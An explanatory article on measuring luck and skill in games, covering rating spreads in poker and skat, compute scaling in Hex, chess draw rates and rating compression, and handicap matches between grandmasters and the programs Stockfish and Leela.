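The amount of luck in a game can have legal consequences. German courts treat poker as a game of chance, which only licensed casinos may offer, but a 1906 ruling classified skat, a three-player card game, as a game of skill. A common test is whether luck accounts for more than half of the result. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) describes how the economists Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler tried to apply this test. They used more than four million online games to give chess, poker and skat players Elo-type ratings, reasoning that ratings spread further apart in a game where skill counts for more.

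The standard deviation of player ratings was over 170 points in chess and no more than 30 in poker and skat. Economists simulated a game that is half luck by replacing every other chess result with a coin toss, which reduced the standard deviation to 45, still higher than in either card game. Edelkamp (2021) reports in *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* that, on the same scale, poker has about as much skill as chess with 75% of the results replaced by coin flips.

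The comparison is between spreads of ratings, so it doesn't mean that chance decides three out of four poker games. If coin flips decided that many chess games, even a perfect player could win only 62.5% of the time, and nothing in the poker data implies such a limit. The spread also doesn't shrink in proportion to the share of coin flips, since deciding half of the games by coin flip removed almost three-quarters of it. This is partly because the coin flips halve small rating gaps and cap large ones at 191 points. The rest is presumably due to noise, because ratings updated after every game have to change in smaller steps when half of the results are random.

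Edelkamp objects that the economists ignored the cards. In skat a strong hand is almost enough to win, and an observer who knows the deal can estimate the declarer's chance of winning before play starts. A rating that allows for this could pick out good players from fewer games, and his own system does. This suggests that some of the apparent luck in card games comes from recording only who won.

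Luck also matters less as games accumulate. According to the economists, a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent has about a 75% chance of being ahead after a hundred games. This fits the square-root law, since a 30-point edge wins 54% of single games and would put the better player ahead after a hundred games about 80% of the time, so 75% implies a standard deviation slightly below 30 points. *Beyond Chance*, a study of online poker, likewise concludes that whether skill outweighs chance depends on how many hands make up "the game of poker". Its simulations took the best and worst performers from one half-year and compared their winnings over a number of hands drawn from the next.

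### Buying wins with computing power

All of these measures infer skill from results, so they can't show what it takes to get better. Jones measured this in experiments with Hex, using programs that learned as AlphaZero did, with a neural network that plays against itself and searches through possible moves to help it choose. His figure of 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute gives the following chances of winning.

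| Training compute, compared with the opponent's | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 10% more | 53% |
| Twice as much | 70% |
| Three times as much | 80% |
| Ten times as much | 95% |

These hold only until the programs reach perfect play. On a 9×9 board, the best program reached it after just under three hours of training on one graphics card.

Jones noticed that the results resemble a lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute then wins exactly two-thirds of the time. This is Tullock's contest formula with a steepness of 1, and Hex is only a little steeper, at about 1.3. Jones guessed that training might amount to collecting a pool of strategies, with the better pick winning, but he called the match serendipity on the evidence he had. He also looked for sudden jumps in strength that might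 mark a key insight, but found that strength rose smoothly with compute.

A program with less training than its opponent can catch up by searching longer during the game. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training could match its opponent with about a fifteenth of the search, and this trade-off held until the search was down to a single position.

Later research supports the general pattern. Neumann and Gros worried that matches between their own programs might distort the ratings, so they recalculated them using only games that involved a solver with a controlled amount of randomness in its moves. Strength rose with network size at almost the same rate as before. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes how to use such regularities to predict which network size will play best for a given budget.

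### Domains without a record

None of these methods works in a domain without a long record of contests, such as war. It takes about 400 contests to distinguish a competitor who wins 55% of the time from one who wins 50%, and no two countries have fought each other that many times under similar conditions.

Even a long record covers only the competitors who took part. When one competitor is far stronger than the rest of the field, depth stops mattering and only the luck term limits how often that competitor wins. But contests between near equals are the worst ones for measuring the luck term. The two versions of the chess model above fit the recorded games about equally well, yet one implies that an infinitely strong player never loses and the other that such a player loses about one game in 29.

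The curve may also change shape between the middle of the field and the top. Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell found that the same gap in skill had different effects at different levels, contrary to what most rating systems assume. This is probably partly due to their scale, which ranks competitors by percentile. In a bell-shaped population, the difference in skill between the 95th and 99th percentiles is larger than between the 50th and 54th. Still, bets based on their curve made a simulated profit on tennis matches in 2023 and 2024, while bets based on the standard formula lost money, so their curve captured something the standard formula missed.

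A clear ranking can also come from something other than skill. Computer science departments have a deeper hierarchy than any sport in Jerdee and Newman's data, but that hierarchy is based on which departments hire whose graduates, and a department's prestige could produce that pattern as easily as the quality of its teaching.

In Hex, enlarging the board while keeping the rules the same widens the range of skill but does not make a given advantage in compute count for more. This is a partial test of the idea that a small edge in skill should count for more in more complex settings. People often reason this way where there are no results to measure, and some of titotal's readers applied the idea to real life because it has far more possible moves than chess. In the curve Jones fitted for Hex, random play is about 240 Elo points below perfect play on a 3×3 board and 1,860 points below it on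 a 9×9 board. (That is a rise of 270 points for each step in width, although Jones's text gives 500.) A tenfold increase in compute was worth 500 points on every board.

Cauwet and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger board can make the same advantage worth more. They tested programs that differ only in how many random continuations they play out before each move. In NoGo, a relative of Go that forbids captures, the gap between the weakest and strongest of seven such programs grew from 186 points on a 5×5 board to 263 on a 6×6 board. In Chinese dark chess, in which players start without knowing which piece is which, about 83 times as much search was worth 271 points on the usual board and 324 on one twice the size. Part of the growth may have occurred only because the strongest programs already played almost perfectly on the smaller boards, so extra search could improve them little.

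## Why do the strongest chess players mostly draw?

A chess player who falls slightly behind has not lost, because the opponent still needs a large enough advantage to force checkmate. The draw margin is the largest disadvantage a player can have and still draw. Beginners often make mistakes much bigger than this margin, so most of their games have a winner. The strongest players rarely do, so most of their games end in draws, and the better player gets few chances to win.

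### How wide the margin is

Stockfish, a free program that has won most of the recent computer championships, rates each position in pawns. Zero means the position is level. The number once reflected the value of a pawn, but the documentation of Stockfish explains that it now depends on results: an advantage of 1.0 gives a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. In September 2026 the developers refitted this scale to about two million games between recent versions of the program. With the values in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a log of Stockfish's test versions, a side with an advantage of x pawns wins with probability

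P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.199))

Putting −x in place of x gives the chance of losing, and the remaining games are draws.

| Advantage in pawns | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 78% | under 0.1% | 61% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 92.5% | 7.5% | under 0.1% | 96% |

The chance of winning rises very little while the advantage is small, then steeply as it nears one pawn. Going from a level position to an advantage of 0.1 pawns adds about 0.4 percentage points, while going from 0.95 to 1.05 adds 12.5 points, about 30 times as much. A side that is half a pawn behind still draws 92% of the time, but a side that is one and a half pawns behind nearly always loses.

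The chance of winning rises steeply around an advantage of 1.0 because Stockfish's developers defined the unit that way. How steeply it rises depends on the games. It goes from 10% to 90% between advantages of 0.56 and 1.44, so a player can go most of the way from a level position to a lost one and still be fairly safe. The unit can change when the developers refit the scale. In September, an advantage that the program used to display as 0.78 became 1.00. The log doesn't include a reason for the change. Stockfish could have become better at winning with small advantages, or its internal numbers could just have changed.

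These figures are for Stockfish playing itself in fast games. The margin is less safe for people, who can easily turn a slightly worse position into a lost one with their next move.

### Smaller mistakes, same margin

A simple model shows why better play leads to more draws. Suppose the stronger player's mistakes add up to less than the opponent's, so the stronger player finishes one pawn ahead on average. The lead varies from game to game with a standard deviation of two pawns, and a player must finish more than one pawn ahead to win. If both players improve until their mistakes are half as large, the average lead and its standard deviation also halve. The margin needed to win stays the same, so more games are drawn.

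| Average lead | Standard deviation | Stronger player wins | Draw | Stronger player loses | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pawn | 2 pawns | 50% | 34% | 16% | 124 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 31% | 62% | 7% | 86 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 7% | 93% | 0.6% | 21 |

The weaker player makes the same multiple of the stronger player's mistakes in every row, yet the rating gap shrinks by more than 80% from the top row to the bottom. The stronger player's losses fall even faster than their wins, so they go from winning about three times as often as they lose to winning 11 times as often. But wins are so rare in the bottom row that the stronger player's expected score there is only 53%.

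Real games follow the same pattern. In Milvang's tournament data, draws between evenly matched players are nearly twice as common among players rated 2400 as among those rated 1800. Chess programs cover a wider range. Pohl (2025), who tests chess programs as a hobby, weakened one program to various degrees and played the versions against each other from balanced openings. The weakest versions were about equally strong and drew about 14% of their games. At the other extreme, Uski reports in *Stockfish 17.1* that two recent versions of Stockfish drew 391 of 400 games.

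### Correspondence chess

People come closest to playing without errors in correspondence chess, where they may take days or weeks over a move and can usually consult databases and chess programs. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between top-rated players in the International Correspondence Chess Federation end in draws. Weaker players draw less often. In a sample of 17,414 games, 47% were drawn when White's rating was below about 2100, 78% when it was between 2100 and 2380, and 87% when it was higher. The lower-rated player won only about 15% of the games that had a winner.

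The federation used to rate its players with a version of the Elo system, and the ratings of its best players stopped changing. The Elo formula allows only small gaps between players who nearly always draw. If 95% of games are draws, a player who wins all the rest has an expected score of 52.5%, which corresponds to a lead of only 17 rating points. The largest possible gap is 70 points when 80% of games are draws, and 191 when half of them are.

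In 2021 the federation asked Mark Glickman, a statistician at Harvard, to design a new system. His model gives draws a weight of their own, which grows with the strength of both players. If the players' strengths are s and t, the chances of a win, a draw and a loss for the first player are in the proportions

e^s : e^(b0 + (1 + b1)(s + t)/2) : e^t

A strength of 0 corresponds to a rating of 1500, and each unit of strength equals about 174 rating points. The constant b0 sets how common draws are at 1500, and b1 sets how quickly they become more common as players improve. Glickman tested the system on 392,658 games from 2016 to 2022. With the constants that best predicted the results, two players rated 1500 draw 42% of the time, and two rated 2500 draw 95%.

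On this scale, a rating gap shows how many games a player wins for each one lost, regardless of how many are draws. A player rated 2700 wins ten games for every loss against a player rated 2300, but about 92% of their games are draws. The stronger player's expected score is therefore about 53%, compared with 91% under the Elo formula. Players who nearly always draw can differ greatly in skill, but the stronger player gains very few extra points.

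The federation did not adopt the version that predicted best because it would have given many strong players ratings above 3000, which officials thought members would not accept. It would also have changed top players' ratings too little after draws, a problem that was one of the reasons for replacing the old system. The version in use since 2023 assumes that players rated 2500 draw 80% of their games with each other, which is less than they really do, so that a draw with a stronger opponent changes their ratings more. Because strong players draw more often, the formula would also have raised both ratings after a draw between equally rated players, so Glickman had to override that effect.

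### The rise in draws after 2020

Draws also became more common in ordinary tournaments after chess programs improved. In the games that Ben-Moshe and Genesove studied, the share of draws rose from about 24% before the Covid pandemic to about 28% after it. The share rose by a similar amount, from 30% to 34%, among pairs of players who met both before and after the pandemic with the same colours, so little of the rise came from more draw-prone players returning.

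The likely cause of the rise in draws is Stockfish 12, which came out in September 2020. It was the first version to judge positions with a neural network, and was about 130 points stronger than the version before. In 36 of the 38 months from October 2020 onwards, the share of draws was higher than in any month before the pandemic. But the researchers could not see which players used the program or how they prepared, and the pandemic may have changed players' habits in other ways.

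Ratings hardly moved, as noted earlier, and the reason lies in how the Elo system updates them. After each game, a player's new rating is

new rating = old rating + K · (S − E)

Here S is the player's score in the game, E is the expected score and K is a constant that sets the size of the change. E depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so if everyone improves by the same amount, the differences stay accurate and ratings don't change on average. More draws between equal players don't change ratings either, because a draw counts as half a win. For example, ignoring the advantage of moving first, two players rated 2000 would each have won about 35% of their games against the other and drawn 30% before 2020. Afterwards, each would have won about 32.5% and drawn 35%. Their average score is 50% in both cases.

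Weaker players seem to have gained more. A rating of 1700 after the change corresponds to about 1906 before it, but 2300 corresponds to only about 2382. The same rating gap therefore became a slightly smaller advantage. In games with an average rating of 2000 and a gap of 200 points, the favourite's chance of winning fell by 5.2 percentage points. Most of those wins became draws, and the favourite's expected score fell by about three percentage points. That could pull ratings closer together over time, but the researchers found only a slight narrowing, and the expected score hardly changed when the same players met again.

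### Rating compression

Rating compression is the shrinking of rating gaps among very strong players as most of their games end in draws. The chess programmer Ed Schröder measured it in 2021 by having programs play against copies of themselves that had twice as much time. The table shows results from his site, Rebel, for one second per move against two. The last column is calculated from the scores and draw rates he published.

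| Program | Approximate rating | Points gained from double the time | Draws | Wins per loss for the side with more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 39% | 3.6 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 58% | 7.5 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 65% | 6.1 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 84% | 5.1 |

Fruit gained about as much from each further doubling of thinking time, with 112 points for going from eight seconds to sixteen. Stockfish 14 gained only 24 points from that step, though this figure is rough because only 27 of the 250 games had a winner. In the contest formula, the steepness m measures how much extra resources count. For thinking time, m is about 1 for Fruit and falls from 0.3 to 0.2 for Stockfish 14.

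Extra time still made Stockfish 14 clearly better. The copy with two seconds won about five games for each one it lost, a better ratio than Fruit's. But it won only 13% of all games, compared with 48% for Fruit, so the rating formula gave it a much smaller advantage. Some of the decline may also come from diminishing returns, since a program that already searches far ahead gains less from searching further.

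The top programs still differ in strength, even though they mostly draw. In the 1990s some people predicted that all games would end in draws once programs could look 14 half-moves ahead. Programs passed that point long ago, yet Stockfish 14 still scored 67% against a copy of itself when it had 16 times as much time as the copy. That result suggests that programs can still improve considerably, so draws at this level show that their mistakes are usually too small to lose the game, not that they play perfectly.

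More recent versions show the same compression. Computer Chess Index (2026) tests Stockfish at three time limits. From version 11 (January 2020) to version 18 (January 2026), Stockfish gained 395 points at the shortest limit but only 225 at the longest. In Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, version 18 was 28 points stronger than version 17.1.

A match can therefore show convincingly which player is stronger even when the rating gap is small. Stockfish's documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scored 58.5%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 60 rating points. Counting only the decisive games, the advantage would be about 390. If two equal programs played 21 decisive games, the first would do at least this well only about once in 9,000 matches. But when nearly every game is a draw, even hundreds of games can leave it unclear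 which program is stronger. In Uski's match, the older version of Stockfish won seven games and the newer one won two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Starting from unequal positions

People who test chess programs get more decisive games by starting from openings that favour one side, usually White. The two programs play each opening twice and switch sides, so neither benefits from the bias. A contributor to a Lichess forum says the openings for testing Stockfish are chosen to have an evaluation of about 1.00, where a win and a draw are about equally likely.

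The win formula shows why. If one program plays enough better than its opponent to gain an extra tenth of a pawn over a game, its rating lead depends on the position the games start from.

| Advantage at the start, in pawns | Rating gap from an edge of 0.1 pawns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 13 |
| 1 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 |

The players and rules are the same in every row, but the same edge in skill has about 18 times as much effect at a starting advantage of 1 as in a level position. Sharpness therefore depends on the position as well as the game. Near the limit of the draw margin, a slightly better move by either side can change the result. Such a move matters less in a level position, where either side can make small errors and still draw, or in a hopeless one, where the losing side is too far behind to recover.

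The Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between chess programs, has used such openings for years. In a report on the contest's 23rd season, the African Chess Confederation explains that programs had become so strong that only heavily biased openings could separate them. If the bias is too large, both programs win with the better side and spectators learn nothing from the pair of games. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* gives the results of Stockfish's title matches. In the season that ended in early 2019, 81 of 100 games were draws and Stockfish won by 10 games to 9. In the 2026 final, only 36 were draws, and Stockfish won by 41 to 23. The opponents were different, so the openings may not explain all of the larger lead. They help explain why Stockfish lost 23 games, since the weaker program also started half of the games with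 an advantage.

Pohl's tests use the same kind of opening. In 120,000 games he reported in 2024, White won 48%, Black won 5% and the rest were draws. The share of draws stayed near half even when he gave two programs enough time for games to average 65 minutes. In August 2025 he split the results of 16 leading programs by colour. Stockfish earned 93% of the available points as White, with the better position, and 43% as Black. The lowest-ranked program earned 61% and 14%. The order of the programs was almost identical for both colours, so the programs better at winning good positions are also better at saving bad ones.

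These openings can also make the gaps between programs look bigger. In *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025), a thread on the forum TalkChess, users compared Stockfish's lead over Torch, a rival program, on two rating lists. The lead was 54 points on Pohl's list, where 48% of games were draws, and 14 points on a list with less biased openings, where about 75% were. One user warned that the lists also used different versions of Torch, different hardware and different methods of calculating ratings.

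Sources also disagree about how quickly games become decisive as the starting advantage grows. The Lichess contributor thinks that an opening evaluated at 0.80 would still produce almost nothing but draws, but by Stockfish's formula White would win about 27% of the games. The contributor may have been thinking of programs with more time to calculate, which defend better.

### Checkers and Go

In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a losing mistake. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but the team had to examine only about 10^14 of them. The draw margin protects a player who avoids losing moves from any opponent, however much more intelligent, even if the player doesn't always find the best move. Frequent draws were a problem in competitive play long before the proof, and players adopted a remedy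 similar to the chess testers'. In many tournaments they choose the first three moves by lot and play each opening twice, once from each side.

Nobody has proved that chess is a draw with perfect play, but Stockfish's draw rate of nearly 100% in level positions makes it likely. One user replied to Uski's match report that computer chess was approaching the draw rate of computer checkers.

Go has almost no draws. Players count the territory they control, and White usually gets 6.5 or 7.5 extra points for moving second. The half point rules out a tie, so a half-point lead is enough to win. In the simple model above, removing the draw margin gives the stronger player a 69% chance of winning in all three rows, which corresponds to a rating gap of 140 points. Both players can therefore make smaller mistakes without narrowing the rating gap between them, unlike in chess.

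If Go players all improve together, their results may not show it, so Shin and colleagues (2023, cited by Ben-Moshe and Genesove) used a program to judge the players' moves. They found that professionals' moves improved after strong Go programs appeared.

Go, like Hex, still has a limit to skill. Between perfect players, whichever side the extra points favoured would win every game, so a match with alternating colours would end level.

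## How large a handicap can greater skill overcome?

Chess testers give one of two equal programs a better opening to make a close contest decisive. Players have long used a larger advantage, called a handicap or odds, to even up games between unequal opponents. The stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. The size of the handicap needed to make the game even is a measure of the gap in skill. If a grandmaster rated 2600 breaks even against a program that starts without a knight, the missing knight makes up for the whole gap in skill between them.

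A player who starts without a knight is about three pawns behind, far outside the draw margin, and would almost certainly lose to perfect play. The stronger player can win only if the opponent's mistakes add up to more than the handicap plus the draw margin. How large a handicap skill can overcome therefore depends on how many mistakes the weaker player makes and how well the stronger player provokes them.

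### An amateur against Stockfish

For *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14, which started each game with various pieces missing. The blogger was rated about 1100 on the FIDE scale and Stockfish about 3549, so the Elo formula gave titotal a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning a normal game. In the table, a pawn counts as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The last column shows how much of the 2,449-point rating gap each handicap made up, calculated from the win rates.

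| Missing from Stockfish's side | Material, titotal against Stockfish | titotal's win rate | Worth in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 39 to 34 | about 2% | 1,770 |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | about 50% | 2,450 |
| Queen | 39 to 30 | about 90% | 2,830 |

When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal lost every game. The winning method was to avoid large blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. A player with an extra queen starts with 30% more material, and the lead grows to 50% (27 points to 18) once both sides have traded off all their bishops and knights. The trades also remove the pieces that Stockfish needs to set traps.

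Removing Stockfish's two bishops helped titotal far more than removing a rook, although two bishops count for only one point more. The missing rook would have spent the opening in the corner, so in the early moves titotal was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms. titotal took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

In Tullock's formula, the win rates imply a steepness m between about 60 and 85 for material, compared with 1.3 for training compute in Hex. These estimates are rough, because nobody can check a 2,449-point gap directly and the 50% figure for two bishops seems to rest on about four games.

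The blogger titotal concluded that some disadvantages in resources are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome, and offered this as a reply to people who think a superior AI would certainly defeat humanity. But titotal also guessed that a human grandmaster playing an amateur without a rook might do better than Stockfish would, because the grandmaster could choose traps that the amateur would fall for.

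### Leela without a knight, a rook or a queen

Leela Chess Zero is a free program that learned chess by playing against itself. Since late 2023 a group of volunteers has adapted it for handicap games, which anyone can play on Lichess. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who estimated the value of an extra knight, tunes the settings and runs most of the programs on his home computers. Most of the results below come from him, though the games are public.

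Before Leela, the program Komodo Dragon had the best record against grandmasters when playing without a knight. In three matches with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move, it won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match at the same speed between Leela, also without a knight, and the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2.

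| Missing from Leela's side | Opponent | Minutes per player + seconds per move | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 + 10 | 18 | 83% |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 16 | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 14 | 68% |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 + 30 | 31 | 71% |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 + 1 | 34 | 41% |

Nakamura is one of the best players in the world at blitz, which is chess with a few minutes per player. According to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025), he meant to play three games against Leela, which started each game without a knight, but he kept going because he wanted a second win. He won the first game, drew two and lost 13, ten of them in a row. That was still much better than other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games without a win.

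*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes the two other matches. Nakamura drew a match of very fast games in which Leela played without a queen. He lost the match in which Leela played without a rook by 9.5 to 4.5. His scores in the knight and rook matches correspond to deficits of about 340 and 130 rating points, so removing a rook instead of a knight helped him by only about 200 points. The conditions also differed, because in the rook match he had the first move in more than half of the games and Leela ran on a faster computer.

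Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the strictest test, held in November 2025. The players competed for prize money, and playing in person ruled out cheating. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. In 31 games that it started without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. This corresponds to a rating of 2321, or 2417 counting only the 17 games against titled players.

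Leela scored better against the stronger players because the program often accepts an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players took those draws, while stronger ones played on and often lost. Many of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and probably better than their ratings, so these figures may understate Leela's strength.

No human won a game with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's scale, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. The winners' high accuracy is partly a result of winning easily, because the scale depends on the chance of winning, which small slips barely change for a player who stays a rook ahead. The losses are better evidence of how hard the games were. Most came from deep complications that a master can usually solve with enough time. In a typical game, one serious error let Leela back into contention and smaller ones decided it. The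 five humans who won did so as titotal had, by simplifying into endgames they could win.

From these results, Kaufman estimated that in slow chess Leela without a rook would be an even match for a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master. He estimated that Leela without a knight would be an even match for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. There is less evidence for the second estimate, since Leela played only two games without a knight in Jerusalem and won both.

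In the largest handicap in the table, Leela played without its queen and its opponent played without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela at these odds over 30 consecutive blitz games. In the first 300 games, with three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86%. Kaufman then added one second per move. After several grandmasters had failed, Jeffery Xiong, whose international blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize in March 2026 with a score of 20 to 14. The next best result was 25 to 32.

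If there were no draws, a player evenly matched with Leela at these odds would score 20 or more out of 34 by luck nearly one time in five. Xiong's win shows that the best blitz players can compete with Leela at these odds, but since many players tried, it doesn't show that he would win a second match.

### What each piece is worth

The results imply that removing the first piece weakens a program far more than removing the next ones. A top program has a rating of about 3500 with all its pieces. If it breaks even with a player rated 2600 when it plays without a knight, the missing knight lowers its rating by about 900 points, close to the thousand that Kaufman had estimated at master level. Removing a rook instead lowers it by only another 200. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimates that each further point of material is worth roughly 70 rating points, so giving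 up a queen instead of a knight, a difference of six points, lowers the rating by about another 420. The 900 is rough because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

Each additional piece that Leela gives up matters less because larger handicaps match it against weaker opponents, who, as Kaufman noted of his students, are more likely to blunder the extra material back.

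Kaufman also argues that the usual piece values describe the endgame. He values a knight at the start of the game at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, in units of one particular pawn. A rook is only a little better than a knight at that point, which fits titotal's experience of having an extra rook that did nothing in the opening.

The blogger titotal might not have beaten Leela even with an extra queen. Leela without a queen performs like a player rated between 2000 and 2700 on Lichess, depending on the time limit. Titotal's Lichess rating for games of about ten minutes or more was 1600. The Elo formula gives a 1600 player an expected score of only 9% even against a 2000 player, but titotal won about 90% of the games when Stockfish had the same handicap. The amount of skill needed to overcome a missing queen therefore depends on what the program is good at, and Stockfish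 is good at playing from roughly equal positions.

### Playing for mistakes

Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the best reply. In a normal game this works against everyone. But a side without a queen is losing after every move if the opponent replies perfectly, so this method gives little guidance about which move a person would find hardest to answer.

The Lichess post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why Leela takes risks in handicap games. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even in the long run against any opponent, including one who always plays rock. Always playing paper would beat that opponent every time, but would lose every time to anyone who noticed and switched to scissors. Leela takes a similar risk in one example when it moves a knight backwards to avoid a trade, although an opponent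 as strong as Leela would probably punish the move. It also steers towards odd pawn structures that people have little experience with.

Leela learned this from practice games that members of the group describe in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (Kaufman). In these games, one side plays with a piece missing, and a neural network that imitates human players controls the other. The two never swap sides, so Leela's network learns how to play from behind for one colour and how people play for the other. This takes 100,000 to 500,000 games, starting from a network that is already strong at normal chess.

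The program also searches through possible continuations to choose a move, and more search can make it worse. The usual method builds a tree of moves and replies and spends more time on whichever moves look best for the side making them. With enough search, the program finds the correct answer to each of its own traps, abandons the trap, and plays as it would in a normal game. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes one part of this method. After a small number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program stops updating its estimate of how likely each reply is. It keeps sampling replies in the same proportions, however bad they turn out to be, and uses the rest of its search to find its own best moves against them.

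Joshi tested both methods against the same opponent in games that the program started without a queen.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with the usual search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Searching 20,000 positions instead of 800 lowered the win rate by ten percentage points with the usual search but raised it by 24 with Joshi's change. At 20,000 positions, the two methods differ by about 450 rating points, ignoring draws, though both programs search the same number of positions. When the group added the change to the version on Lichess, its rating against people rose by about 150 points.

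This style doesn't depend on human psychology alone. One TalkChess user thought it would work badly against other programs, but Kaufman replied that the side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. In the group's tests, programs that imitate players rated 2500 did about as well against Leela as real players with that rating, and the handicap versions were much better than any normal program. Kaufman expects a smaller advantage against traditional programs, which make fewer human-like mistakes.

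Leela can win with one piece missing, but it still needs enough pieces to create threats. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post that graphs results from Lichess, one commenter who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess describes needing about nine games to beat Leela when it played without its knights and bishops. With only a queen and two rooks besides its pawns and king, Leela had few moves to choose from, and once some of those pieces were gone, the commenter could check each possible threat. A large enough handicap therefore increases the material the stronger side must win back and also removes the means of winning it back.

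### Trading skill for time

Thinking time helps the human more than almost anything else. Leela always plays quickly, and if its position is lost against good play, better moves can't save it unless the human makes mistakes. The human makes fewer mistakes with more time.

The grandmaster Awonder Liang played fast and slow games against Leela, which started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that he lost six and drew four of the ten games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. In the four slower games he won one and drew three. Joel Benjamin, a lower-rated grandmaster, then played slow games against Leela at the same handicap over three days. According to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), he led 4 to 3 before the last game, which guaranteed him at least a drawn match.

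Extra thinking time measurably helps the human player. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz against grandmasters in the world's top 50, but at 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, about 600 points lower. Over 40 moves, a blitz player with three minutes plus two seconds per move has 260 seconds, while a player in Jerusalem had 6,600, about 25 times as much. Each doubling of the human's time is thus worth nearly 130 points. Kaufman separately guessed that tripling Nakamura's time would gain him about 200 points, which also comes to nearly 130 per doubling. In the contest formula, this is a steepness of about 1, the same as for the old chess program Fruit when its own thinking time was varied.

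Three times as much time, then, would help Nakamura about as much as Leela giving up a rook instead of a knight. The 600-point estimate is uncertain because the blitz and slow games had different opponents. Kaufman says the gap between these speeds is usually estimated at about 500 points, and he suspects that a handicap widens it.

The speed of play matters most when the handicap is large. A contributor to the thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* estimated the rating a person needs to break even when Leela has no queen. The estimate was about 2350 with five minutes per player and no added time, or with three minutes plus two seconds per move. It rose to about 2550 with one minute plus one second per move. With one minute and no added time, only Nakamura seemed to have a chance.

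Some chess programmers think this makes the blitz results nearly worthless. Christopher Whittington objected that people make silly oversights in fast games and asked for matches with at least half an hour per player. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that titled players would not play long games for small prizes, and that computer cheating is harder to detect in long games. He accepted that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games. But he thought a strong grandmaster with three minutes plays about as well as a player rated 2200 with 30 minutes, so blitz results still indicate how Leela would do against a weaker player with more time.

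### Who chooses to play Leela

By December 2025 Leela had played more than a million handicap games on Lichess, about 700,000 of them without a queen. With so many games, chance hardly affects the results. They can still be biased, because the players decided whom to play, how fast to move and when to stop.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests two reasons why its writer won more often than the graphs predicted for a player of the same rating. People who begin to win consistently stop playing or choose a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing find the games interesting and continue. Players also tend to copy Leela's quick moves and think less than they would against a person. A commenter added that people resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. The writer guessed that together these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of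 hundred points.

Some players bias the results the other way. Another commenter, with a blitz rating of about 2470, played some 70 games against Leela without a queen and stopped after his or her score rose above 50%. Practice also helps, as players learn which positions to avoid. Xiong had a losing record on his first day of the challenge and credited his later success partly to playing many very fast games against the version without a queen. Kaufman mentions that another grandmaster, David Paravyan, played well over a hundred blitz games against Leela without a knight before he won one.

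The Jerusalem event avoided the worst of these problems, since the players had a reason to try hard, played at their own speed and could not choose to stop after a good or bad run. But it was much smaller, and with only 31 games, Leela's estimated rating of 2321 could easily be 100 points too high or too low.

### Weak programs that beat strong ones at Go

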